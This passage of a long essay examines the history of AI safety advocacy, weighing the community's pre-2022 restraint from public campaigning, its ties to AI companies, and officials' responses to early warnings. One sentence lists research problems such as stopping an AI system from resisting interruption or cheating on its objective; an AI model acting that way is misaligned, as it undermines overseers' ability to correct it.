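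Cotton-Barratt called the models crude, and replacing one person's guesses with another's could reverse the answer. He was also writing mainly about research. But he did consider the credibility risk that defenders of restraint emphasise. If a large effort gave the impression that AI was coming soon, it might "look silly" when nothing happened, and people might then ignore warnings about the later, more likely date. He thought it should be possible to guard against this. He also suspected that people's dislike of looking silly made them neglect the early scenario more than they should, which is close to what critics of restraint say now.

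### Credibility before demands

Muehlhauser, a funder, gave similar advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (posted as lukeprog, 2021), addressed to longtermists, people who give special weight to effects on the distant future. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with veterans of the field and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk.

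He therefore suggested that people build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service, and use it once the goals were clearer. He expected an "AI crunch time" in which governments and companies would make the most important decisions. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. Technology and security officials in the United States and China, and companies with very large computing resources, would make many of those decisions.

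Patience was reasonable given that forecast, and nothing since has refuted the forecast, because it was about when the big decisions would come. Public attention arrived much sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT 16 months after the essay, when anyone who had followed the essay's advice from the start would still have been quite junior.

The plan also depended on the goals becoming clearer. Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, himself included, had tried to clarify them for years with little success. A reader replied that almost nobody had really tried, having seen no serious attempt to list plausible goals, run scenario exercises or agree on what short-term progress would look like. If the reader was right, the community was waiting for an answer it had made little effort to find. Rethink Priorities did not send out its survey of possible goals until more than a year later.

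The community's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had a historical model for quiet influence. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with the break-up of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, whose experts produced an influential report on keeping those weapons under control. Open Philanthropy wrote that stories like this "help inspire and inform" its grants on AI. But legislators in 1991 already knew what a nuclear weapon could do, so the experts only had to bring them a plan. Before ChatGPT, AI experts would have had to persuade legislators that there was a problem, and a good report alone is less likely to do that.

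### Friends in the companies

In his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world in which oil companies and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, because two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable.

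Alexander fairly explained why someone might want to end the friendship between AI safety researchers and AI companies. Many safety researchers believed that AI could end the world and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it, so they had good reason to want a delay. They could show some disapproval when friends joined AI companies, or push for regulation even if they expected it to be clumsy. Regulation had effectively stopped the genetically modified crop industry in Europe and the nuclear power industry in the United States.

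He nevertheless favoured caution, for reasons that Grace summarised a few months later before arguing against them. Besides the familiar fear of losing a race, he valued the companies' goodwill. Unlike environmentalists with Exxon, safety researchers had friends and colleagues at the companies building the most advanced systems, and those people might listen when it mattered.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply that took its title from Alexander's analogy, added that the two groups of AI researchers were friendly because both ultimately wanted a technological utopia built mainly with AI. That shared goal makes cooperation easier, but it is also a reason to be wary of their judgement, because people who want a product and like its makers tend to find good arguments for leaving the makers alone. A commenter on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that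 effective altruists might at some point have to put aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

The most visible result of this goodwill is that company leaders signed the 2023 statement. But signing did not commit them to anything specific, and goodwill is harder to keep once a bill would cost the companies money.

### What campaigning does to a group's honesty

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had a different reason for restraint. He worried about what advocacy would do to the advocates, and did not much mind annoying people at AI companies. In an online discussion of ways to slow AI down, he argued that a community that spent most of its time on something like political advocacy "would very quickly go insane", because campaigners are always tempted to exaggerate, and once they do, scrupulous people leave and everyone's ideas about the problem become muddled. He especially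 did not want young people to spend their first years in the field persuading others of things they had barely had time to think through.

Habryka argued against the suggestion that the community could sacrifice a little integrity while the world was at stake and go back to normal afterwards. He said clear thinking would matter most when events became chaotic. In his example, the rationalist community noticed COVID-19 before most people but then kept itself locked down too strictly for too long. He said a group with billions of dollars to direct would also attract people who wanted to manipulate it, and members who caught each other reasoning badly would stop trusting one another. He added that people who have given up some honesty care less about giving up more, so they may never go back.

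There is some evidence of the temptation he described. In 2023, ControlAI put a picture of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on its social media page with a quotation saying there was a one in four chance that AI would cause human extinction. Amodei had given a range of 10 to 25 per cent, and he was describing the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, not specifically extinction.

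Quiet advice has the same problem. A person who had worked on ControlAI's campaign and spent time in Washington said the campaign's staff constantly asked whether what they were saying was true, while policy people in Washington often withheld information or framed things misleadingly on purpose. Habryka himself thought policy staff who concealed their affiliations would find it very hard to regain trust once found out. His argument is therefore a reason to stay out of politics altogether, and it gives little support to a community that avoided campaigns but placed people in government.

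Strict norms against persuasion also had a downside. In 2022, organisers ran a contest for short, clear statements of the risks from AI, and many LessWrong users objected that it was too political. One organiser wrote in the 2023 thread that such norms made sense for research but had discouraged advocacy that much of the site now considered necessary.

### A blank piece of paper

Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) gives the best account of how experts turned their standing into influence. Leicht explains that politicians in 2023 urgently wanted to understand AI and readily admitted that they didn't. Few people could explain it well, and many of those who could were worried about safety. They offered politicians what he calls a package deal, a sound briefing that came with a warning. Hardly anyone had firm opinions yet, so advocates had a "blank piece of paper"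 and could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about the power of big technology companies.

Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates several times while he was Britain's prime minister. Leicht credits those meetings with the founding of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and with the summit at Bletchley Park. Other countries then set up their own institutes, and the summit led to commitments from governments and companies and to an international scientific report. The institute is probably the strongest example for defenders of restraint. In the 2023 thread, one reader called the British funding "far and away the biggest win to date" in reply to the commenter who rejected the premise of failure.

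It is less clear how much of this depended on restraint. Politicians asked for briefings because ChatGPT had startled them, and experts were scarce because the subject was new. Restraint may have helped by leaving those experts without a party label or a record of failed campaigns, so a Conservative prime minister could listen to them without seeming to take a side. But AI policy was also unformed in 2017. Defenders of restraint have to assume that early campaigners would have ruined the chance to shape it later, although such a small group might have had little effect.

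According to Leicht, the method had stopped working by 2025. Politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, and no longer wanted an introduction. Many of them also associated safety with the Biden administration's approach to regulation, and anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a contested Californian bill on AI safety. A reader compared this with the American debate over a nuclear test ban in the 1950s and 1960s. Scientists who supported a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists then questioned that expertise before Congress, and the public became less willing to see any of them as objective.

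Leicht also traces the community's present weakness to its early choices. He argues that it set out to be an elite movement, and that its organisations, leaders and style of argument developed to suit that aim. Voters tell pollsters that they support AI safety rules but do not rank them among their priorities, and neither American party has adopted the issue as its own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says more bluntly that the field "excluded the public by design". If Leicht is right about both periods, restraint helped the community win in 2023 but left it without the popular support to defend what it had won. He does not think more public campaigning would have been an easy fix because, he says, the notable exceptions to the elite strategy either backfired or came from fringe groups.

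### FTX and the fellows

Two events unrelated to early campaigning also damaged the community's reputation. One was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors and had supported work on AI risk. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Critics can fairly question how much years of care about credibility had achieved if one donor could do so much damage.

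In the *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* thread, some people doubted that the public connected FTX with AI safety at all. Another commenter thought that journalists and officials certainly did, partly because FTX had owned a large stake in Anthropic. On this view, the scandal "seriously undermined" the standing of the community's most powerful members but left them with enough to remain influential. The British government announced its institute within a year of the collapse, which supports the claim that they kept some influence. But the announcement fits equally well with politicians needing advice on AI so badly that they did not look closely at who was giving it.

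A participant in a later conversation even suspected that the FTX scandal had helped. In this person's account, it discredited the senior people who had been urging caution, and others then felt free to speak. The open letters and articles of 2023 followed and finally moved policy. Others replied that ChatGPT had emboldened people, and that Yudkowsky had become outspoken well before FTX failed.

Quietly placing people in policy jobs also drew criticism. In 2023 Politico reported on policy fellows in Washington whose salaries came from the community's funders. A member of the community summed up two of its articles as an attempt to show that effective altruists had much unaccountable power there. Muehlhauser had openly recommended Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship in his 2021 essay, and paying for fellows is common in Washington. But a fellow with an undeclared worry about extinction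 can look like a plant, while someone who argues for a policy in public has made their aims known. The articles gave the same impression as a suggestion innocently made by the reader who started the 2023 thread, which was to place a generation of trained people in key posts "like sleeper cell agents".

The defenders' best reply is that the advisers did ordinary jobs and had no secret plan. The Washington commenter in the thread reported finding no hidden missions or powerful coordinating group. That may well be true, but an adviser whose influence depends on seeming neutral loses some of that influence once people start asking who pays. Quiet work therefore also risked credibility, and the community had been taking that risk for years.

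The best-known converts also did not need anyone to protect their credibility. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, both began warning about it prominently in 2023 and said that recent progress had changed their minds. Defenders can answer that serious arguments were already available to the two men because Bostrom, Russell and others had spent years developing them in books and papers. That is a good reason to value the research, but the researchers could have published all of it and lobbied as well. A crude campaign in the 2010s might have made the subject too embarrassing for a leading scientist to touch, but Hinton seems unlikely to have minded, since he left Google at 75 so that he could speak freely.

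## The case that early publicity was itself the harm

Critics and defenders of restraint mostly argue about its effect on officials, journalists and voters, but a few writers think the early warnings did their damage among technology founders and investors. In their view, ambitious people learned from the warnings that AGI was possible and would be immensely powerful, and some of them set out to build it. These writers think a louder community would have led people to start more companies, or to start the same ones sooner.

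Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who has followed the rationalists since at least 2013, makes this argument most fully. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he wrote that the people who feared AI had "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". He compared them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal-fired power stations. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already made a similar accusation.

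Landau-Taylor also says the outcome was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected a campaign about the dangers of AGI to help when it might inspire people to build it. Both knew the argument and agreed that this could easily happen, he says, but neither explained why the benefits would be larger. This is his own memory of private conversations, published 12 years later. He admits he got the details wrong, since he had imagined a race against foreign projects rather than one between American companies seeking profit.

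Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of one's aim, and thinks activist groups often do this. A warning can have this effect by giving someone the idea of doing what it warns against. For example, campaigning against mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might be very dangerous) also tells the world that someone could make it. Ngo thinks the risk is greatest when campaigners have no good proposal for what their listeners should do, because most of what listeners then do with the information won't help. He believes this happened with AI when early advocates made people aware of AGI but offered few ways to reduce the danger, so much of the new interest went into founding companies.

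In the years Landau-Taylor and Ngo discuss, the community was cautious about approaching legislators but much less so about approaching rich people in technology. Neither of them is describing lobbying when he talks about that period.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The community helped it find money. Its first investor, according to Landau-Taylor, was Peter Thiel, who also funded Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) and an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel at that conference and secured his backing. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to rationalist causes, was another early investor.

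Some evidence suggests that the community also influenced the founders' ideas. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. But she also writes that Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted to hasten "the singularity", the moment when machine intelligence would transform the world, and only later came to expect disaster. Some of his early influence may therefore have come from his enthusiasm, which would make it poor evidence against issuing warnings. Hassabis was already looking for an investor when he met Thiel, so the meeting explains how DeepMind got its money better than why anyone wanted to build AGI.

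### OpenAI

The evidence is best for OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, about seven months before OpenAI's launch. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A longer copy of the email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes his proposal for a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. He expected to attract many of the top 50 or so researchers with start-up pay, while a nonprofit held the technology for the world.

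Musk gave a similar account in court. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that he said AI "could also kill us all" and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had not cared enough about safety. Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk testified that this insult was the reason OpenAI existed, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*. He had wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant an open-source nonprofit.

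Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, since his case rested on the claim that he had paid for a charity. OpenAI's lawyer said Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not control it. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute was about promises and money, so the verdict does not settle what first inspired anyone.

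The older emails are more reliable because they were not written with a jury in mind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". It also quotes two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, on his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". A year later, Brockman and Sutskever had the same worry about Musk and told him that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

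Fear of AGI in the wrong hands was therefore a real motive for founding OpenAI. Landau-Taylor claims that Yudkowsky's arguments "explicitly inspired" the founding team and that a Future of Life Institute conference was the more immediate prompt. Musk and Sutskever signed the institute's 2015 open letter there and helped found OpenAI within the year. The timing fits this claim, but Altman's email and Musk's testimony emphasize Google and Page. The community's arguments probably helped persuade the founders that AGI mattered, but rivalry with Google probably did more to make them start a company.

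Fear was not the only motive either. Altman later wrote on his blog that he and his cofounders started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible and could be "the most impactful technology in human history". That belief can come from a warning, but also from science fiction or from working on computers. Altman's recollection of how unusual the idea was supports Landau-Taylor's argument more strongly. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI project. When so few people took AGI seriously, a small community that did could have had a lot of influence on the next company.

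Altman's email also fits Ngo's point about missing proposals. Altman considered whether anyone could stop AI, decided that nobody could, and moved straight to building it. A credible plan for controlling AI might have changed his answer, though he might also have ignored it because he plainly found the project exciting.

The community helped OpenAI directly once it was founded. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Landau-Taylor adds that effective altruist leaders had been inviting the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at their conferences since 2015. Critics can reasonably hold this against the community, but grants and recruitment are different from publicity. The community could have warned the public without supplying the companies with staff.

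### Anthropic

The case about Anthropic rests mostly on Landau-Taylor's word. He says that siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei cited rationalist ideas about alignment to justify leaving OpenAI and founding Anthropic in 2021. He also points to personal and financial ties. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest, and FTX got its stake in Anthropic by investing $500 million early on.

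The ties make the community's influence likely, but Landau-Taylor does not quote the founders on their reasons. The Amodeis already worked at a company trying to build AGI, so they hardly needed anyone to tell them it might be possible. If Landau-Taylor is right, safety ideas gave them a reason to leave and start a competitor. The harm would then have come from the belief that careful people should build AGI first, which the community could have rejected while still warning about the danger.

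### Whether someone would have built it anyway

A reply to Ngo, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* (2025), offers simpler explanations for the same events. Activists spend time around the people who cause the problem they care about, so they can appear to have caused it even when they changed nothing. Some listeners remember only half of a message, in this case that AI was huge but not that it was a huge threat. Some businessmen who didn't care about safety talked about it to raise money.

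The reply's main objection is that Ngo compares the community with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. Its author instead asks who would have taken the community's place, and guesses that it would have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the risks. By that standard, the community did "well above replacement". This is the right kind of comparison, but nobody can check the guess because the alternative movement never existed. The author also agrees with Ngo about much of the history, including that the community's mistakes drew more attention to AI and that opportunists fooled many grantmakers.

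In the comments, Ngo accepted that people could use the word "pessimization" to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult. He had criticised other writers for comparing the real world with a perfect one. He still thought the pattern was real, but said it should count against the idea if he could not describe its mechanisms more precisely. One reader thought movements that backfired had usually just been unlucky and made one or two big mistakes.

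The risk of backfire also applies to nearly everything else the community does. *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, a collection of remarks mostly from late 2025, includes Karnofsky's worry that alignment research might give people a false sense of security or draw them away from a better approach. In the same collection, the researcher Wei Dai argues that solving the safety problems company leaders already understand can do harm, because the leaders will then release powerful systems sooner, while problems they don't understand remain. The compiler doubts that anyone can weigh such effects well enough to say whether a given project helps on balance. If the compiler is right, the risk of backfire is no more a reason to avoid campaigning than to avoid research or quiet expert advice.

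A different reply is that capable AI was coming anyway. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to work before OpenAI existed. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in pictures far better than earlier software. Musk testified that Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He meant this as a reason for founding OpenAI, but it also suggests that Google could have made much progress without any competitor. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017.

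The techniques would probably have appeared without the community's warnings, but companies might have taken longer to spend huge sums on them or release them to the public. Even a three- or four-year delay would matter a good deal to people who wanted more time for safety research, though there seems to be no good estimate of how long the delay would have been. Critics of restraint also face a problem if better hardware and deep learning made the companies more or less inevitable, because an early campaign to slow them down might then have failed.

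### Founders and legislators

A founder who hears that AGI will be immensely powerful can start a company. Most voters can't, and legislators can restrict the technology, fund it or do nothing. How Thiel, Musk and Altman responded is therefore weak evidence of how the public or Congress would have responded to a campaign.

Landau-Taylor disagrees. He expects that if the American government becomes convinced AI is powerful, it will develop it for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful technology for a century. This is a version of the old fear of a race between states. Alexander's example of nuclear power counts against this argument, since the government built nuclear weapons and still regulated civilian reactors very heavily. Military interest in AI would make restrictions harder to win but would not rule them out.

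He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling complicated problems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, partly agreed with his criticism of the community's leaders but disagreed about delay. The commenter argued that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller accidents first, and that slower development would give people more time to learn from them.

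Landau-Taylor is more persuasive in arguing that the community hasn't agreed on what to ask for. Some people in it want the law to require AI models to pass safety tests, while others think such tests would give false reassurance. Some want to keep the West ahead of China, and others want a treaty with China. An official who learns only that AI is powerful has to decide alone what to do about it, much as Altman did in 2015.

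Influential recruits can also change sides. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's work, but Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a lecture in which he said that the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023, and the judge in his case remarked that he was doing so "despite these risks".

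The argument about early publicity is therefore strongest against persuading rich and talented people that AGI would be powerful without asking them for anything specific. That persuasion happened while advocates were holding back from politics, so the argument is a poor defence of avoiding legislators. A public campaign with a clear policy ask would have spread the same exciting idea, but Thiel, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all heard it by the middle of 2015, so the extra harm might have been small. But if researchers were afraid even to discuss an AGI project in 2014, a campaign that made the subject respectable could have done more harm by helping the new companies hire them.

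## How press and officials received warnings before 2022

An early campaign could have worked only if someone in power was willing to listen. People warned the public and politicians about advanced AI between 2014 and 2017, and many of the replies are recorded in interviews, official reports and letters to governments. Most AI researchers who replied thought the danger was too far off to act on, and officials usually accepted their judgement. But some officials were curious, and the AI safety community asked them for very little.

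### Overpopulation on Mars

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave similar warnings, and Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Their fame helped get the subject into the newspapers, but critics could easily dismiss the warnings because neither man was an AI researcher.

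Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had already processed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people. He guessed that an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He made the Mars comparison again at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

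Ng argued that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet, though he did not claim that AI would always be safe. His argument was close to what Ord had written in 2014 about distant dangers, but Ord concluded that people should recruit, learn and gain influence in the meantime, while Ng concluded that they should do something else. The interviewer also asked whether AI might be sentient in 40 years and noticed that Ng did not answer the question. As evidence that practitioners disagreed, the same article mentioned that Demis Hassabis had made Google set up an AI ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind.

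Even a mild public request could attract ridicule. The open letter of January 2015, which Hawking and Musk signed, asked only for research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas. In January 2016, it gave the award to the "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse (ITIF 2016). Gizmodo traced ITIF's complaint to the letter. The alarmists won 27 per cent of a public vote, beating nine other nominees, including states that had limited automatic licence plate readers, but an open vote among joke candidates is a poor guide to public opinion.

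The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios frightened policymakers and the public, and would probably erode their support for AI research. He evidently thought that officials might take the warnings seriously. Not everyone in computing shared his view of the signatories. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post from ACM Ubiquity, a magazine for computer scientists, called the prize "dumb".

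### Advice to the White House

Despite the ridicule, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took up the subject. In May 2016, it announced workshops on the benefits and risks of AI, including one in June on safety and control. It also asked the public for written advice and published the replies in *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to The National Law Review's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October.

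MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the White House report at length. The report described how machines might improve themselves until people lost control of them, possibly ending in extinction, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that it accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

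The second reason applies only to measures that are useful whether or not the fears are correct. A limit on how powerful a system a company may train is worth having only if they are correct, so anyone who wanted one would have had to persuade officials that the danger was real enough to justify policies of its own.

The first reason depended on a forecast. The writers cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. That was 24 years away, so "decades" was a fair summary. But governments plan power stations and pensions over longer periods, and an official could have read the same survey as a reason to begin preparing. The writers preferred to watch for signs. Researchers had told them that general AI might be approaching when a robot could do all ordinary housework, when one method replaced many specialised ones, or when systems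 could apply what they had learned to new tasks.

President Obama took a similar view in an interview with Wired that MIRI also quotes. He thought it prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it was going to take three or five decades, he said, later generations would notice it approaching and work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. According to a second-hand account, he asked scientific advisers about *Superintelligence* and decided to ignore it because the threat was not immediate. That account may not be accurate in every detail, but it fits what he said in public.

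### What the experts asked for

The White House's scepticism rested on expert advice. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive, and complained about the attention given to "celebrity non-experts".

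Business groups and think tanks were blunter. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that people feared rogue AI because they misunderstood what AI was. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

Some replies were more worried. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research into systems that would learn what their users wanted, so that researchers could start before serious problems arose. AAAI called safety research urgent and wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also thought the government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still supervise them.

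The AI safety community asked for research too. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four "shovel ready" topics: how to supervise a system that rarely receives feedback, how to stop it from resisting interruption, how to stop it from cheating on its objective, and how to teach it what people value. The Future of Life Institute wanted more money for a long list of technical problems. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, suggested encouraging developers to cooperate so that they would not race each other. But he also wrote that "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and AI could do so much good.

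MIRI published only a selection of the replies, so others may have asked for stricter rules. Among the extracts it chose, the closest to a restriction is AAAI's suggestion about automated decisions. MIRI thought AI might kill everyone, yet it had asked for less regulation than AAAI, whose members were sceptical of that danger. When the White House report appeared, MIRI called it "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable.

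Opponents of regulation also used the community's moderation to support their case. Hagemann, for example, quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best way to manage AI was to speed up safety research, not to slow the technology down. Defenders of restraint can say that moderate advice kept the community welcome in Washington. Critics can reply that officials had no reason to consider a law when even the people most afraid of AI were advising against one.

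Others thought the White House was being too calm. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the University of Wisconsin scientist Hibbard (2016) mocked a passage comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and suggested comparing it to the first appearance of life on Earth instead. He suspected that OSTP's staff knew they were understating the matter and wanted to avoid alarming the public. Most readers probably got a simpler version, such as Mlot's (2016) PCMag story, headlined "We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots".

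### Parliament hears both sides

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also published a report on 12 October, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). Its sources were similar to OSTP's. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), taken that May, it had written evidence from AAAI and the Royal Society, and a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute later noted that the committee had cited evidence from its researcher Cotton-Barratt.

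The committee proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *Back to the future* (2016). Tania Mathias, the acting chair, thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector. But she called it "vital" that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social consequences begin now, Business Insider reported in *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

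This is fairly good evidence that a small group could get MPs to consider its views. Four organisations with few staff shared the work of one submission, and MPs used it. A standing commission would also have let the organisations present new evidence each year, which is how Segerie thinks officials learn. But the MPs could only make recommendations to the government, and a citation doesn't show that Cotton-Barratt changed anyone's mind. The committee was also studying robots, jobs and privacy, so its interest in AI doesn't show that it was interested in superintelligence.

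Catastrophic risk researchers continued to receive such invitations. The Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning later held a session on technology with Simon Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Sessions like this are typical of quiet expert advice. Informed people speak to legislators, but the legislators choose the subject and nobody has to follow up.

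### Musk and the governors

Musk asked for much more than the research groups had. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that governments had to regulate AI before something went wrong, because afterwards would be too late (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). He wanted regulators to make every company pause and check that its work was safe. Otherwise, he said, shareholders would ask each company why it was moving more slowly than its competitors. The open letter of March 2023 made a similar demand.

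The governors' reactions differed. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, told NPR that "you could have heard a pin drop" (*Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). He had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had been trying to cut regulations and was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with".

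Hickenlooper also repeated Musk's case for acting early, saying that once a government starts to regulate something, everyone has an interest in it, and a new rule takes something away from somebody who already has it. Critics of restraint now make much the same argument about the years before ChatGPT. Hickenlooper suggested that governors from both parties should work together on possible solutions.

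Musk brought the governors no particular solution. When Ducey asked what they should do, Musk told them to start by finding out what was happening in AI, and predicted that they would then be "extremely scared", according to The Nevada Independent. That was sensible advice, but it gave them no bill to introduce or agency to fund. Alfour's complaint that advocates must give a politician something to do applies well here. A specialist with a modest proposal could probably have got a meeting by calling Hickenlooper's office that week.

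A meeting might not have led to anything. Hickenlooper gave his interview three days after hearing Musk, one of the most famous businessmen in the world, and that kind of enthusiasm often fades. Musk also spent only a small part of the hour on AI, and he talked about driverless cars and space travel as well.

AI researchers mostly disagreed with Musk. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected five replies for Discover magazine. Oren Etzioni, who had already argued with Dafoe and Russell about the subject, called the warning a distraction from jobs and weapons. He said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Martin Ford, who had written a book about automation and jobs, thought the worry was legitimate but concerned events at least 30 to 50 years away. He feared that restrictions would help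 China get ahead.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected that building machines as intelligent as people would take at least another 50 years. He also trusted a "healthy research community" to have safeguards ready by then. McAleese estimated that this community had a few hundred people at most, and its members had done little to tell the public how few they were.

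Walsh wanted governments to regulate AI immediately, starting with biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the use of personal data. The other two experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative for the engineering body IEEE, also talked mainly about developing AI responsibly in the present. Several of Musk's critics were therefore willing to discuss rules for AI, but they didn't want superintelligence to be the reason for them.

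### An email to 7,300 legislators

These reactions all come from people whom journalists or committees chose to ask. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank on an experiment with a much larger and more ordinary group. They emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, as they describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

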